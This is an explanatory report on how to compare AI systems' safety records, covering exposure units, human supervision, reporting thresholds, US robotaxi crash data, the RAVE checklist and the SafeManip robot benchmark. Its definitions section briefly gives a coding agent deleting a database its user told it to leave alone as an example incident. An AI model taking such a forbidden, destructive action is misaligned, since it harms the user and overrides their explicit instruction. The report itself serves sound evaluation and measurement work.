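# Comparing the safety records of AI systems: exposure, human supervision and reporting rules

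## What a safety record contains and why two records rarely compare

An AI system's safety record is a count of what went wrong while people used the system, compared with how much they used it. A robotaxi company may publish crashes per million miles. A hospital can count a diagnostic tool's harmful recommendations, and a software firm can count the forbidden actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer largely on its own. Regulators, insurers and buyers would like to use such counts to tell which of two systems is safer, but the counts can differ for reasons unrelated to how well either system works. One system may have done more work or easier work, a person may have been at hand to stop its mistakes, or its owner may have had to report less.

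### The basic terms

An *incident* is an event that counts against a system's safety, such as a coding agent deleting a database its user told it to leave alone. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which an incident could have happened, which for a robotaxi is usually measured in miles driven. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the *incident rate*, so a diagnostic tool with 6 harmful recommendations across 20,000 patients has a rate of 0.3 per thousand patients. Dividing one system's rate by another's gives the *rate ratio*. If another tool has a rate of 0.6 per thousand patients, its rate ratio against the first is 2.

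The *comparator* is what an AI system is compared with: another system, people working alone, or people working with a tool. A hospital might compare a diagnostic tool with its own doctors reading the same scans unaided.

The *operating domain* is the set of places, conditions and tasks in which a system works. In driving, engineers call it the "operational design domain". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

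The *supervision level* is the extent to which a person watches, approves or can take over what the system does. An agent that waits for its user to approve every command works under closer supervision than the same agent running overnight with nobody watching.

Finally, the *reporting threshold* is the least serious event that a rule or custom requires someone to record. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets one for cars with driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a manufacturer must report a crash if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was hit, so a crash that only dents a bumper falls below the threshold.

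### Driving levels and who the record describes

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for describing human supervision. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the driver and the system divide the work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Taking over when the system cannot continue | Domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
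| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, while Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

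Suppose a Level 2 car drifts toward a barrier and its driver steers it back. No crash happens, and nothing enters the record. If a Level 4 car with an empty driver's seat drifts the same way, the system either corrects itself or hits the barrier. A Level 2 crash record therefore describes a pair, a machine and the person supervising it. It leaves out every error the driver caught and includes crashes the driver helped to cause. A Level 4 record from driverless operation describes the machine, more or less alone. ("More or less" because a remote worker may still advise it. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed.)

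A driving system's level number does not show how much supervision it had. SAE International assigns levels by what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a Level 4 test car stays at Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. One company's Level 4 record can therefore mix supervised miles with driverless ones. The levels also describe the role a person is supposed to play, so a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver. A single car can offer several levels, such as Level 2 assistance on the highway and Level 4 parking, so the level belongs to the feature in use, not the car.

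SAE International treats its levels of driving automation as categories, not a ranking of merit, so a higher level doesn't mean a safer system. It wants any description of a feature to give both the level and the operating domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task.

### A formula with four terms

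A short formula shows how these differences combine:

expected reported incidents = N × e × (1 − c) × r

- N is the exposure, for example in millions of miles.
- e is the *unsupervised rate*, the incident rate the system would have in the given domain with no supervisor present.
- c is the *catch rate*, the share of would-be incidents that the supervisor prevents.
- r is the share of the remaining incidents that someone reports.

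N × e is the number of incidents that would happen if nobody stepped in. Multiplying by (1 − c) removes the incidents the supervisor prevents, and multiplying by r removes those that are never recorded. The result is a long-run average, and the actual count in any one year will vary around it by chance.

Suppose two systems each drive one million miles in the same domain, and every crash is reported (r = 1). System A would crash 20 times per million miles on its own, but its drivers prevent 90% of those crashes, so its record contains 20 × 0.1 = 2 crashes. System B has no supervisor and crashes 4 times per million miles, so its record contains 4. A's record has half as many crashes as B's, even though A would crash five times as often without supervision.

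The same example written as a ratio shows where the reversal comes from:

A's count ÷ B's count = (N ratio) × (e ratio) × ((1 − c) ratio) × (r ratio) = 1 × 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5

Only the e ratio concerns the driving of the two systems themselves. The other three factors describe how much they drove, who was watching and what got written down, and any of them can swamp it. If A's manufacturer heard of only half its crashes, A's expected count would fall to 1 and A would look four times as safe. If A drove ten million miles instead of one, its count would rise to 20, and a reader who looked at raw counts would think it five times as dangerous. (That happens to be the right answer about the unsupervised systems, by accident.)

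Both 2 and 20 are valid figures for System A. The 2 is relevant to someone who plans to supervise the system from behind the wheel, while the 20 is relevant to a company that wants to remove the driver.

The catch rate, c, needs particular scrutiny because the incident count depends on the errors the supervisor misses. If A's drivers catch 80% of errors instead of 90%, they miss twice as many, and A's count rises from 2 to 4, the same as B's. An analyst who sees A's 2 incidents but does not know c could infer an unsupervised rate of 10 per million miles (if c is 0.8), 20 (if it is 0.9) or 40 (if it is 0.95). Narrowing that range requires estimating what would have happened without the supervisor, which cannot be done from a list of crashes.

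The formula also applies to other fields if the units are changed. For a diagnostic tool, N could be patients, c the share of harmful recommendations that a doctor rejects before they reach a patient, and r the share of the remaining harmful ones that staff report. For a coding agent, N could be tasks, and the supervisor is whoever reads its commands before approving them. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) expect medical systems and autonomous agents to raise the same measurement questions as automated driving. They work through only the driving case, however, and leave open how far their proposals transfer.

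### Where the formula is too simple

Supervisors cause incidents as well as prevent them. A startled driver can grab the wheel and swerve into the next lane, and a doctor can overrule a correct recommendation. One way to account for this is to add a term s for the incidents that supervisors cause per unit of exposure, which turns the formula into N × r × (e × (1 − c) + s). If A's drivers caused one crash per million miles, A's record would show 3 incidents instead of 2, and one of the three would not be the system's error. In the US, a crash is reportable if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the system's record can include a crash that the driver caused after taking over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, has asked NHTSA to record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact so that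 researchers can identify such cases (IIHS, 2026).

The same supervisor's catch rate can also vary. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the monotony of supervising a Level 2 system can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The kind of error matters too, since a slow drift out of lane leaves time to react and a sudden swerve may not. Suppose that 16 of System A's 20 errors are slow and 4 are sudden, and that drivers catch all the slow ones and half the sudden ones. They catch 18 of 20, which is the 0.9 in the example. If the same cars and drivers move to streets where the 20 errors split evenly, the drivers catch 15 and the catch rate drops to 0.75. The record then shows 5 incidents instead of 2, even though the system errs as often as before and the drivers catch the same share of each kind of error.

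This also means that c and e may not change independently. If a software update halves A's unsupervised rate to 10 per million miles, the drivers may relax, as people tend to when they rarely have to intervene. If their catch rate then falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the record still shows 2 incidents, and the improvement in the machine doesn't appear in the count.

The unsupervised rate is meaningful only for a given domain. The example above put both systems in the same one. If A had driven in a crowded city and B on an empty freeway, the fivefold difference in e could have come entirely from the roads. A system's crash rate is always specific to the roads, hours and weather in which it drove.

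The reporting share r varies with severity, because serious incidents are more likely to be recorded than minor ones. A single value of r works only if e and r refer to the same kind of incident. For example, a crash rate that includes every scrape cannot be used in the formula with a reporting share calculated from hospital cases.

### The US crash database

The main public source on automated driving in the United States lacks several of the four terms. Since 2021, a regulation called the Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA. It covers Level 2 driver assistance and "automated driving systems", the collective name for Levels 3 to 5. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA counts 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with Level 2 systems from June 2025, when the current version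 of the order took effect, to the end of that year.

The two crash counts cannot be compared directly because the exposure is unknown. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to submit how many vehicles they have made or operate, or how far those vehicles travel, and the agency does not adjust the counts for miles or operating domain. Level 2 systems are already on millions of privately owned cars, while robotaxi fleets are far smaller.

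The systems are designed for different amounts of human supervision, and the database records this poorly. A Level 2 car has a driver who is supposed to be watching. Some vehicles with automated driving systems carried a test driver and others did not, and companies do not have to report how many miles each group drove. IIHS complains that NHTSA's field for the type of automation also groups Levels 3 to 5 together, although a Level 3 system relies on a person to take over and a Level 4 system does not.

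Companies must also report a wider range of crashes for automated driving systems than for Level 2 systems, including crashes after which a vehicle was towed and some that caused only property damage. They are more likely to learn of these crashes, too. According to NHTSA, vehicles with automated driving systems tend to have advanced recording equipment and can usually send detailed crash data promptly, whereas the maker of a Level 2 car may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Between two makers of Level 2 systems, the one with better data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

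Most people want to know the remaining term, the unsupervised rate, but nobody can calculate it from the counts of 517 and 787. Information about the domain is also incomplete, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether a vehicle was inside its operational design domain when it crashed. The two counts are equally consistent with automated driving systems being much safer or much less safe than Level 2 systems.

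NHTSA built the database to find defects, and between June 2025 and July 2026 the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Reading the database as a safety ranking is a mistake, and Lin and colleagues' central complaint. They find a similar problem in California's older reports on self-driving tests. Those reports gave exposure in miles, along with "disengagements", the occasions when the automation stopped driving or a test driver took over. But each developer chose its own routes and conditions, so a low disengagement figure could mean a capable system or an easy road.

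Some of the missing figures would take little effort to supply. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but for no other robotaxi company. In April 2026 IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location from every fleet, and Waymo said it supports the institute's recommendations, according to the Axios article *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. After considering public comments, NHTSA kept its reporting order in its current form. It is now drafting a rule to add the reporting requirements to its permanent regulations.

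## Stating the question and choosing the unit of exposure

If every robotaxi company published its mileage, anyone could work out their crash rates, but deciding which company was safer would still require a definition of "safer". In *RAVE checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025) give whether an automated driving system is "safer than human drivers" as an example of a question that is too broad, because it doesn't specify which crashes count or which drivers the system is compared with. They prefer to ask whether the system has a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than people driving in the same area.

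### Five choices to make before counting

An evaluator has to choose whether to assess the safety of the machine alone or of the machine with its supervisor. In the earlier example, System A had a better safety record than System B with its drivers on board, but would have had a worse one without them.

The choice of comparator can also change the answer. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, separates "status quo" questions from "expectations" questions. A status-quo question compares the system with the drivers now on the road, including those who are drunk or speeding. An expectations question compares it with a higher standard, such as a driver who is sober, rested and attentive. If current drivers crash 4 times per million miles and careful drivers crash 2 times, a robotaxi that crashes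 3 times is safer than current drivers but less safe than careful ones.

The question also needs to specify which harm to count, because the choice can change which group looks safer. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, calculated how often human-driven passenger vehicles crashed on US surface streets (roads other than freeways) in 2022. In Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, vehicles were in crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death slightly less often than in the country as a whole (0.10 compared with 0.11 per million miles), but they were in fatal crashes a third more often (24.2 compared with 18.0 per billion miles).

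The operating domain matters at least as much. The same study estimated that 1.21 vehicles per million miles were involved in police-reported injury crashes nationally, compared with 3.98 in San Francisco. A San Francisco robotaxi fleet with a rate of 2 would therefore be 65% above the national figure for human drivers but about 50% below the local one.

Finally, the evaluator must choose a period and a software version. Suppose a fleet had 10 crashes in its first million miles and, after a software update, 2 in its second million. Its all-time rate is 6 per million miles, which describes neither version. The latest version's rate is 2, but it has driven so little that chance could explain much of the difference between the versions. Scanlon and colleagues describe compromises, such as a rolling window that covers the most recent driving. They want researchers to choose the window before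 looking at the results, since anyone who tries several can pick the most flattering.

Once all five choices are made, the question might be: over the past year, did version 5 of this robotaxi, with nobody in the driver's seat, have fewer airbag-deployment crashes per million miles on San Francisco's surface streets than human-driven passenger cars did there? This much detail makes the question clumsy, but it means that people who disagree about the answer are answering the same question.

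### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose writing down the question together with the assumptions that connect it to the data, in what they call an *evaluation contract*. They want evaluators to start the contract from the claim or decision at stake, because they think people too often start from the data they already have and stretch it to cover a claim.

They describe four ways in which data can fail to support a claim. The table applies all four to an invented case in which a hospital group uses staff complaints to argue that diagnostic tool X harms fewer patients than tool Y.

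| Mismatch | In the hospital example | What to write in the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | Staff complain about slow software as well as harmful advice | The capability in question, and why the counted event reflects it |
| Exposure | X read 5,000 scans and Y read 50,000 | The opportunities for an incident, and the denominator that counts them |
| Domain | X does routine screening and Y works in an emergency department | The users, places and conditions to which the claim applies |
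| Capture | Y's hospital logs complaints automatically and X's relies on paper forms | How events enter the record, and who classifies them |

Lin and colleagues link capture to a governance problem. The company that runs a system usually has the best logs and mileage figures, but it also has an interest in the result. Excluding the company would often make a serious comparison impossible, so they ask for open definitions and methods, outside audits and replication by independent researchers. They also want developers to plan the contract before deployment, because nobody can later log exposure that the system failed to record.

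The contract is a useful but fairly abstract discipline. Anyone who fills it in must name a denominator, but Lin and colleagues offer no method for choosing between two plausible ones. So two rival companies could each write a complete and honest contract using the unit that suits them best.

### The RAVE checklist

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is narrower and more practical. It covers studies that compare the past crashes of driverless vehicles with a benchmark, usually human drivers. It grew out of a meeting of researchers, insurers and companies in Washington in January 2024. Its fifteen recommendations fall under quality and validity, transparency, and interpretation, and are divided into 43 items. Scanlon and colleagues mark 28 items "required" and the other 15 "recommended". "Required" means that researchers should follow the item where it applies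 and the data allow.

The required items include stating a specific question, matching the units of outcome and exposure on both sides of the comparison, and saying whether a human operator or supervisor was present. Accounting for differences in driving conditions is only recommended. That seems lenient, since the human injury-crash rate can be three times as high in San Francisco as the national average, but the data needed to account for such differences often don't exist.

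Where some bias is likely to remain, Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to test how far the result depends on their assumptions, or to err on the side of understating the automated system's safety. Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, and this advice runs against those companies' interests. Understating the new system's safety suits a comparison with human drivers, but not one between two AI systems, because any assumption that understates one system's safety makes the other look safer by comparison. An evaluator comparing two AI systems therefore has to recalculate the result under several assumptions.

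One recommendation is that researchers report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1,000,000 miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, which makes the improvements look equal. In crashes per million miles, the first system has a rate of 1 against a benchmark of 1.33, a reduction of 25%, and the second has 2 against 4, a reduction of 50%. Rates per mile can also be added together, unlike miles per incident, so 5 minor and 10 major incidents per million miles make 15 in total.

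### What makes a good unit

Insurers have long experience of choosing units of exposure, because a premium depends on how much exposure they are covering. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001), a textbook for actuaries, recommends a unit that the insurer can determine, that responds to changes in the risk, and that keeps past data usable. Its example is insurance for workplace injuries, where benefits depend on wages, so payroll tracks the insurer's likely losses better than the number of employees does.

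For comparing AI systems, the actuaries' advice can be adapted into three tests:

- The unit tracks opportunities for harm. If conditions stay the same and the unit doubles, the expected number of incidents should double too.
- Both systems can report it, using the same definition, and an outsider can check it.
- The system cannot inflate it by its own behaviour. Otherwise a system can lower its incident rate without preventing a single incident.

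In driving, past practice is a strong reason to use miles as the unit of exposure. Scanlon and colleagues found nearly 20 benchmarking studies of automated driving from the past decade, and all of them used distance. Past practice matters less for new kinds of AI, which have little history to stay consistent with.

No common unit passes all three tests perfectly, and each favours a certain kind of system or use:

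| Unit | What it favours | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles | Freeway driving | A car covers long distances with few junctions or pedestrians |
| Hours | Slow driving and waiting | Time accumulates while the car hardly moves |
| Trips | Short trips | Each trip contains less driving |
| Vehicles | Fleets that sit idle | A parked car counts as much as a busy one |
| Patients | Tools that see healthy patients, or see each patient once | Fewer decisions per patient can go wrong |
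| Tasks | Short and simple assignments | Each task has fewer steps that could do harm |
| Actions | Systems that work in many small steps | Harmless steps swell the denominator |

Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets. In Scanlon and colleagues' benchmark study, human-driven passenger vehicles had 4.10 police-reported crashes per million miles on surface streets, compared with 3.43 on all roads. A company that adds freeway service can therefore expect its crash rate per mile to fall even if its cars drive no better.

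Changing the unit of exposure can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles. Fleet A runs 20-mile freeway trips at an average of 50 miles per hour, and Fleet B runs 2-mile downtown trips at an average of 10 miles per hour.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | 3 | 5 |
| Hours driven | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Trips | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Crashes per million miles | 3 | 5 |
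| Crashes per 100,000 hours | 15 | 5 |
| Crashes per 100,000 trips | 6 | 1 |

Fleet A is safer per mile, but Fleet B is three times as safe per hour and six times as safe per trip. All of these figures are correct. A city planner estimating crashes from a given amount of traffic could reasonably use miles, while a passenger who wants to know the risk of a typical ride needs trips. Neither figure shows which fleet has the better driving software, because the fleets drive on different roads.

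### Crashes, crashed vehicles and empty miles

Two rates "per mile" can measure different things. Suppose two people each drive a million miles and then collide with each other. The crash-level rate is one crash in two million miles, or 0.5 per million. The vehicle-level rate is 1 per million, because each driver has had one crash in a million miles.

A robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars and divides by the distance its cars drove, which gives a vehicle-level rate. The human rate used for comparison must also be vehicle-level. Scanlon and colleagues counted about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That comes to 1.86 crashes per million miles, but 3.29 crashed vehicles per million miles, a rate 78% higher. They name five earlier publications that compared a vehicle-level rate for automated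 cars with a crash-level rate for humans. In such a comparison, a robotaxi fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look about a third worse than human drivers, although its rate is about a quarter lower than the human vehicle-level rate.

Robotaxis drive some of their miles empty, on the way to a passenger or back to a depot. Those miles belong in a rate of all crashes, because an empty car can still hit a pedestrian. They are less suitable for a rate of injuries to people inside the car, because an empty robotaxi has no one to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. If a robotaxi fleet drives 40% of its miles empty, its count of injured occupants will tend to be lower for that reason alone.

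A crash rate must count only crashes that happened during the miles in its denominator. For example, a fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has an overall rate of 2 per million miles. If it carried passengers for 6 million of those miles, dividing all 20 crashes by 6 million gives 3.3 per million, which overstates the rate for occupied miles unless every crash happened with a passenger on board.

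The system also partly controls how many miles it drives. A robotaxi that takes a detour to avoid a difficult turn adds easy miles to its record. The detour may well be sensible, but crashes per completed trip between similar points would be a fairer way to compare the risk of getting passengers where they want to go.

### Counting opportunities directly: SafeManip

A mile or a task can contain many chances of harm or almost none, so one option is to count the chances. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI models that control robots, using simulated kitchens and tabletops. It tested five models on 50 kitchen tasks and seven models on 40 tabletop tasks, with 50 attempts at each task. Software monitors checked every attempt against safety rules in eight categories. For instance, a robot should keep a stable grip on an object until it lets go, and should not reach into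 a half-open drawer.

A *triggered event* occurs when one of these rules applies. Picking up a bottle triggers the rule about grip, and letting go triggers a rule that the bottle should come safely to rest. The per-trigger rate is the number of violations divided by the number of triggered events. Huang and colleagues compared it with a per-episode rate, the share of attempts that contained at least one violation. If a robot picks up ten bottles in one attempt and drops one, its per-trigger rate for the grip rule is 0.1, but the whole attempt counts as unsafe in the per-episode rate.

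In the kitchens, the per-episode rate rose fivefold, from 12% on "atomic" tasks, which involve a single skill, to 60% on the longest tasks. The per-trigger rate rose by a factor of only two and a half, from about 0.03 to about 0.075.

A rough calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose each triggered event carries an independent 3% chance of a violation. An attempt with 4 triggered events has an 11% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.97⁴). An attempt with 12 has a 31% chance, although the robot is exactly as reliable as before. If the chance per event also rises to 7.5%, the figure for 12 events becomes 61%. On these invented trigger counts, a longer task would raise the per-episode rate a good deal by itself, and lower reliability would account for the rest. (Real violations are not independent. In the kitchens, an attempt that broke the collision rule broke it three to four and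 a half times on average.)

Huang and colleagues interpret the higher per-trigger rate as a real loss of reliability on long tasks. That is plausible, but the rate pools different rules, so it could also rise because long tasks trigger a larger share of the rules that robots break most often. The rule against touching clean items after raw food has an extremely high rate, with 1.15 to 1.96 violations per trigger. A robot can break this rule repeatedly after one contact with raw food, so counting triggers undercounts the opportunities for violations.

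The rates per episode and per triggered event ranked the models identically for safety in both simulators, but differed on which hazards mattered most. Collisions were the most frequent violation in the kitchens, where each attempt triggered the collision rule 8 to 19 times on average and the rule about releasing objects only about twice. Per triggered event, the risks were comparable. As tasks got longer, the time robots spent breaking a rule also fell per triggered event but not per episode. In this benchmark, someone choosing a robot could have used either rate, but an engineer deciding what to fix would have drawn different conclusions from each.

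### When a system adds to its own denominator

The per-trigger rate tracks opportunities for failure well, but a robot can lower its rate by creating extra triggers. Suppose two robots each put away 100 plates. The first grasps each plate once and drops 5. The second needs four grasps per plate and drops 12. It drops more than twice as many plates as the first, but it looks safer per grasp, with 12 drops in 400 grasps (3%) against 5 in 100 (5%).

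SafeManip's results contain this kind of behaviour. On tasks of similar complexity, failed attempts triggered more events than successful ones but covered a smaller range of rules, because the robots kept retrying, grasping again and bumping into things. Unintended contact triggers the collision rule, so a robot that brushes against more objects increases its own denominator. Huang and colleagues take the fall in triggered events among more capable models as evidence that the count reflects real behaviour. The count does reflect real behaviour, but the fall also means that a robot's skill partly determines the denominator they use to judge its safety.

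Even with the fumbling, failed attempts had roughly 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones. A comparison of three differently trained versions of one model shows the problem more clearly. Across the three, task success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations and triggered events both fell by 26%, so the per-trigger rate hardly changed. Huang and colleagues conclude that violations fell because exposure fell, with no gain in reliability per opportunity. But for a person sharing the kitchen, a quarter fewer violations over the same set of tasks is an improvement, and the per-trigger rate doesn't reflect it.

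Splitting the rate into two factors keeps both pieces of information:

violations per task = triggered events per task × violations per triggered event

The neat robot drops 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 plates per plate put away, and the clumsy one drops 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. The number of plates is a better main denominator than the number of grasps because the person assigning the work sets it and because it is easier to check. SafeManip's monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, but physical robots would have to estimate them from noisy sensors, and two manufacturers might well count grasps differently.

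Counting incidents per assigned task can make a robot look safer just because it does less. In an exploratory test, Huang and colleagues gave one model a long list of safety instructions. Its violation rate fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but its success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. An incident rate per assigned task should therefore be reported with the completion rate.

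## Making the counted events the same

A well-chosen denominator doesn't help much if the two numerators count different events. A robotaxi company may have to report a scratched bumper, while a human driver can scratch one and tell nobody. If the company's cars and a group of human drivers each have ten such scrapes over the same distance, and only the company reports them, its record looks worse although the driving was equally safe. In the formula from the first section, only r, the share of incidents that someone reports, differs between the two.

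### What companies and drivers report

Until June 2025, the Standing General Order required companies with automated driving systems to report almost any contact that caused even slight damage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold for reporting crashes. Companies now have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag deployed or someone was taken to hospital. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. If the damage is likely to be less than that, a company has to report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

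Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a state threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona.

| Event | Robotaxi company, before June 2025 | Robotaxi company, now | Human driver, $1,000 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another car bumps the stopped vehicle, $400 damage | Must report | No report | No report |
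| The vehicle backs into a post, $400 damage | Must report | Must report | No report |
| Two cars collide, $3,000 damage, nobody hurt | Must report | Must report | Must report, often doesn't |
| A passenger goes to hospital | Must report | Must report within five days | Must report, sometimes doesn't |

Because of the amendment, a fleet's reported crash count can fall after June 2025 even if its driving doesn't change. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the case in the first row as an example. Such cases were common. In 58% of the older incidents that Teoh and colleagues analysed, the automated vehicle was standing still just before the crash. A chart of reported robotaxi crashes that runs through 2025 therefore combines counts made under two different reporting rules.

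Companies and drivers also differ in how fully they follow the reporting rules. A company must report a crash even if it has only heard an allegation, for instance from a news story or a lawsuit, and it faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it doesn't. Drivers have a reason not to report crashes, because a report can raise their insurance premiums. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) puts the unreported share at 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes.

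NHTSA does not intend to make these counts comparable. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the order is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency dropped most minor bumps to stationary vehicles from the order because those reports rarely helped it find defects, so researchers have to align the counts themselves.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

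For the IIHS study of Waymo, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, all filed under the older rules. They narrowed these down in four steps to make the counted events the same.

The first step was to remove duplicates, which left 977 incidents. Companies often filed several updates on one crash, and sometimes two companies reported the same crash. For example, General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise, both reported Cruise's crashes.

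Next they removed 239 incidents. Some happened off public roads, such as in parking garages. In others, a person was driving or there was no real crash, as when a parking-gate arm came down on a car. They also removed two incidents whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

In the third and hardest step, the three researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Repair costs and towing would have been misleading guides, because a light knock can break a costly sensor and even leave the car needing a tow. The researchers always counted an incident as reportable if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but then left the scene, they judged a police report unlikely. They classed 80 incidents as reportable, 79 as "maybe"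 and 577 as not reportable. Including the maybes gave 159 crashes, or 22% of the 736 incidents.

Finally, they restricted the comparison to Waymo, the only company with published mileage. Waymo had 89 of the 159 crashes, and 64 of those happened with no human driver on board, over 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years, with freeways excluded, had about 901,500 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, a rate ratio of 0.32.

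| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The increase in Austin means very little. At the human rate, Waymo would have expected 1.9 crashes in its 555,000 miles there, and it had 2. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48% below the human one. (The preprint gives the increase as 3% and IIHS's announcement as 4%, because of rounding.)

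Before the third step, the sample still contained 372 driverless Waymo incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. An analyst who removed the duplicates and irrelevant cases but skipped the reading would have concluded that Waymo's cars crash almost twice as often as human drivers.

### Which way the remaining bias runs

The comparison depends heavily on three people's judgement, and two features of the method probably make Waymo look worse than it should. First, Waymo's count includes the uncertain cases. Without them, Waymo would have 25 crashes and a rate of 0.50 per million miles, 88% below the human rate. Second, real drivers don't report every crash that a reasonable person would. Waymo's count can therefore include a kind of crash that is missing from the human count whenever the driver didn't report it.

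Other features of the comparison favour Waymo. The companies wrote the crash descriptions, nearly all of which had some text blacked out, and a phrase such as "sustained minor damage" can describe a wide range of damage. Arizona's lower threshold also adds smaller crashes to the human count for Phoenix, where Waymo drove more than half of its miles. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust their main figures for this, although they ran a sensitivity analysis.

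They also checked their judgements by looking in the reports for signs of police involvement. They found such signs for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of those they had judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. Because many of the crashes judged reportable showed no sign of police involvement, they concluded that their method overstated the number of crashes people would report.

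Applied to all 736 incidents, the same percentages imply that police were involved in about 180, more than the 159 the researchers kept. So the check doesn't show that they kept too many. They may have kept too few, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since some officers may have come only because the car was a robotaxi.

A better test is how much miscoding it would take to eliminate the gap between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes instead of 64. The researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 driverless incidents they judged not reportable, or 45%, to account for the difference. If they wrongly rejected 16%, the share with signs of police involvement, Waymo would have about 113 crashes and a rate of 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

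The overall direction therefore looks secure, but the 68% figure looks less so. The San Francisco result is more fragile, because 14 more crashes there would eliminate Waymo's advantage.

### Other remedies and what they cost

Reading descriptions takes a lot of work, and more as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable, noting that a similar analysis with only six more months of data, up to June 2025, covered nearly 50% more incidents. They want NHTSA to introduce standard damage codes, such as "scratched bumper" or "broken glass", to reduce the need to interpret each description. Until that happens, researchers have three main alternatives.

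One method is to set a *severity floor*, counting only events so serious that both sides report nearly all of them. Airbag deployment is a good floor because both databases record it and nobody has to judge how bad the damage was. Injury grades are harder to match because NHTSA's categories for automated vehicles differ from the scale in police data.

Counting only crashes above a minimum severity also helps when comparing Level 2 systems with more automated ones, because it excludes the property-damage crashes that companies have to report only for the more automated systems. The count still omits serious crashes that the maker of a Level 2 car never hears about.

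Counting only crashes above a minimum severity excludes most of the data. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 14 involved a confirmed injury and only 2 a serious one. A minimum also limits what the comparison can show, because a system that avoids serious crashes could still be poor at avoiding small ones.

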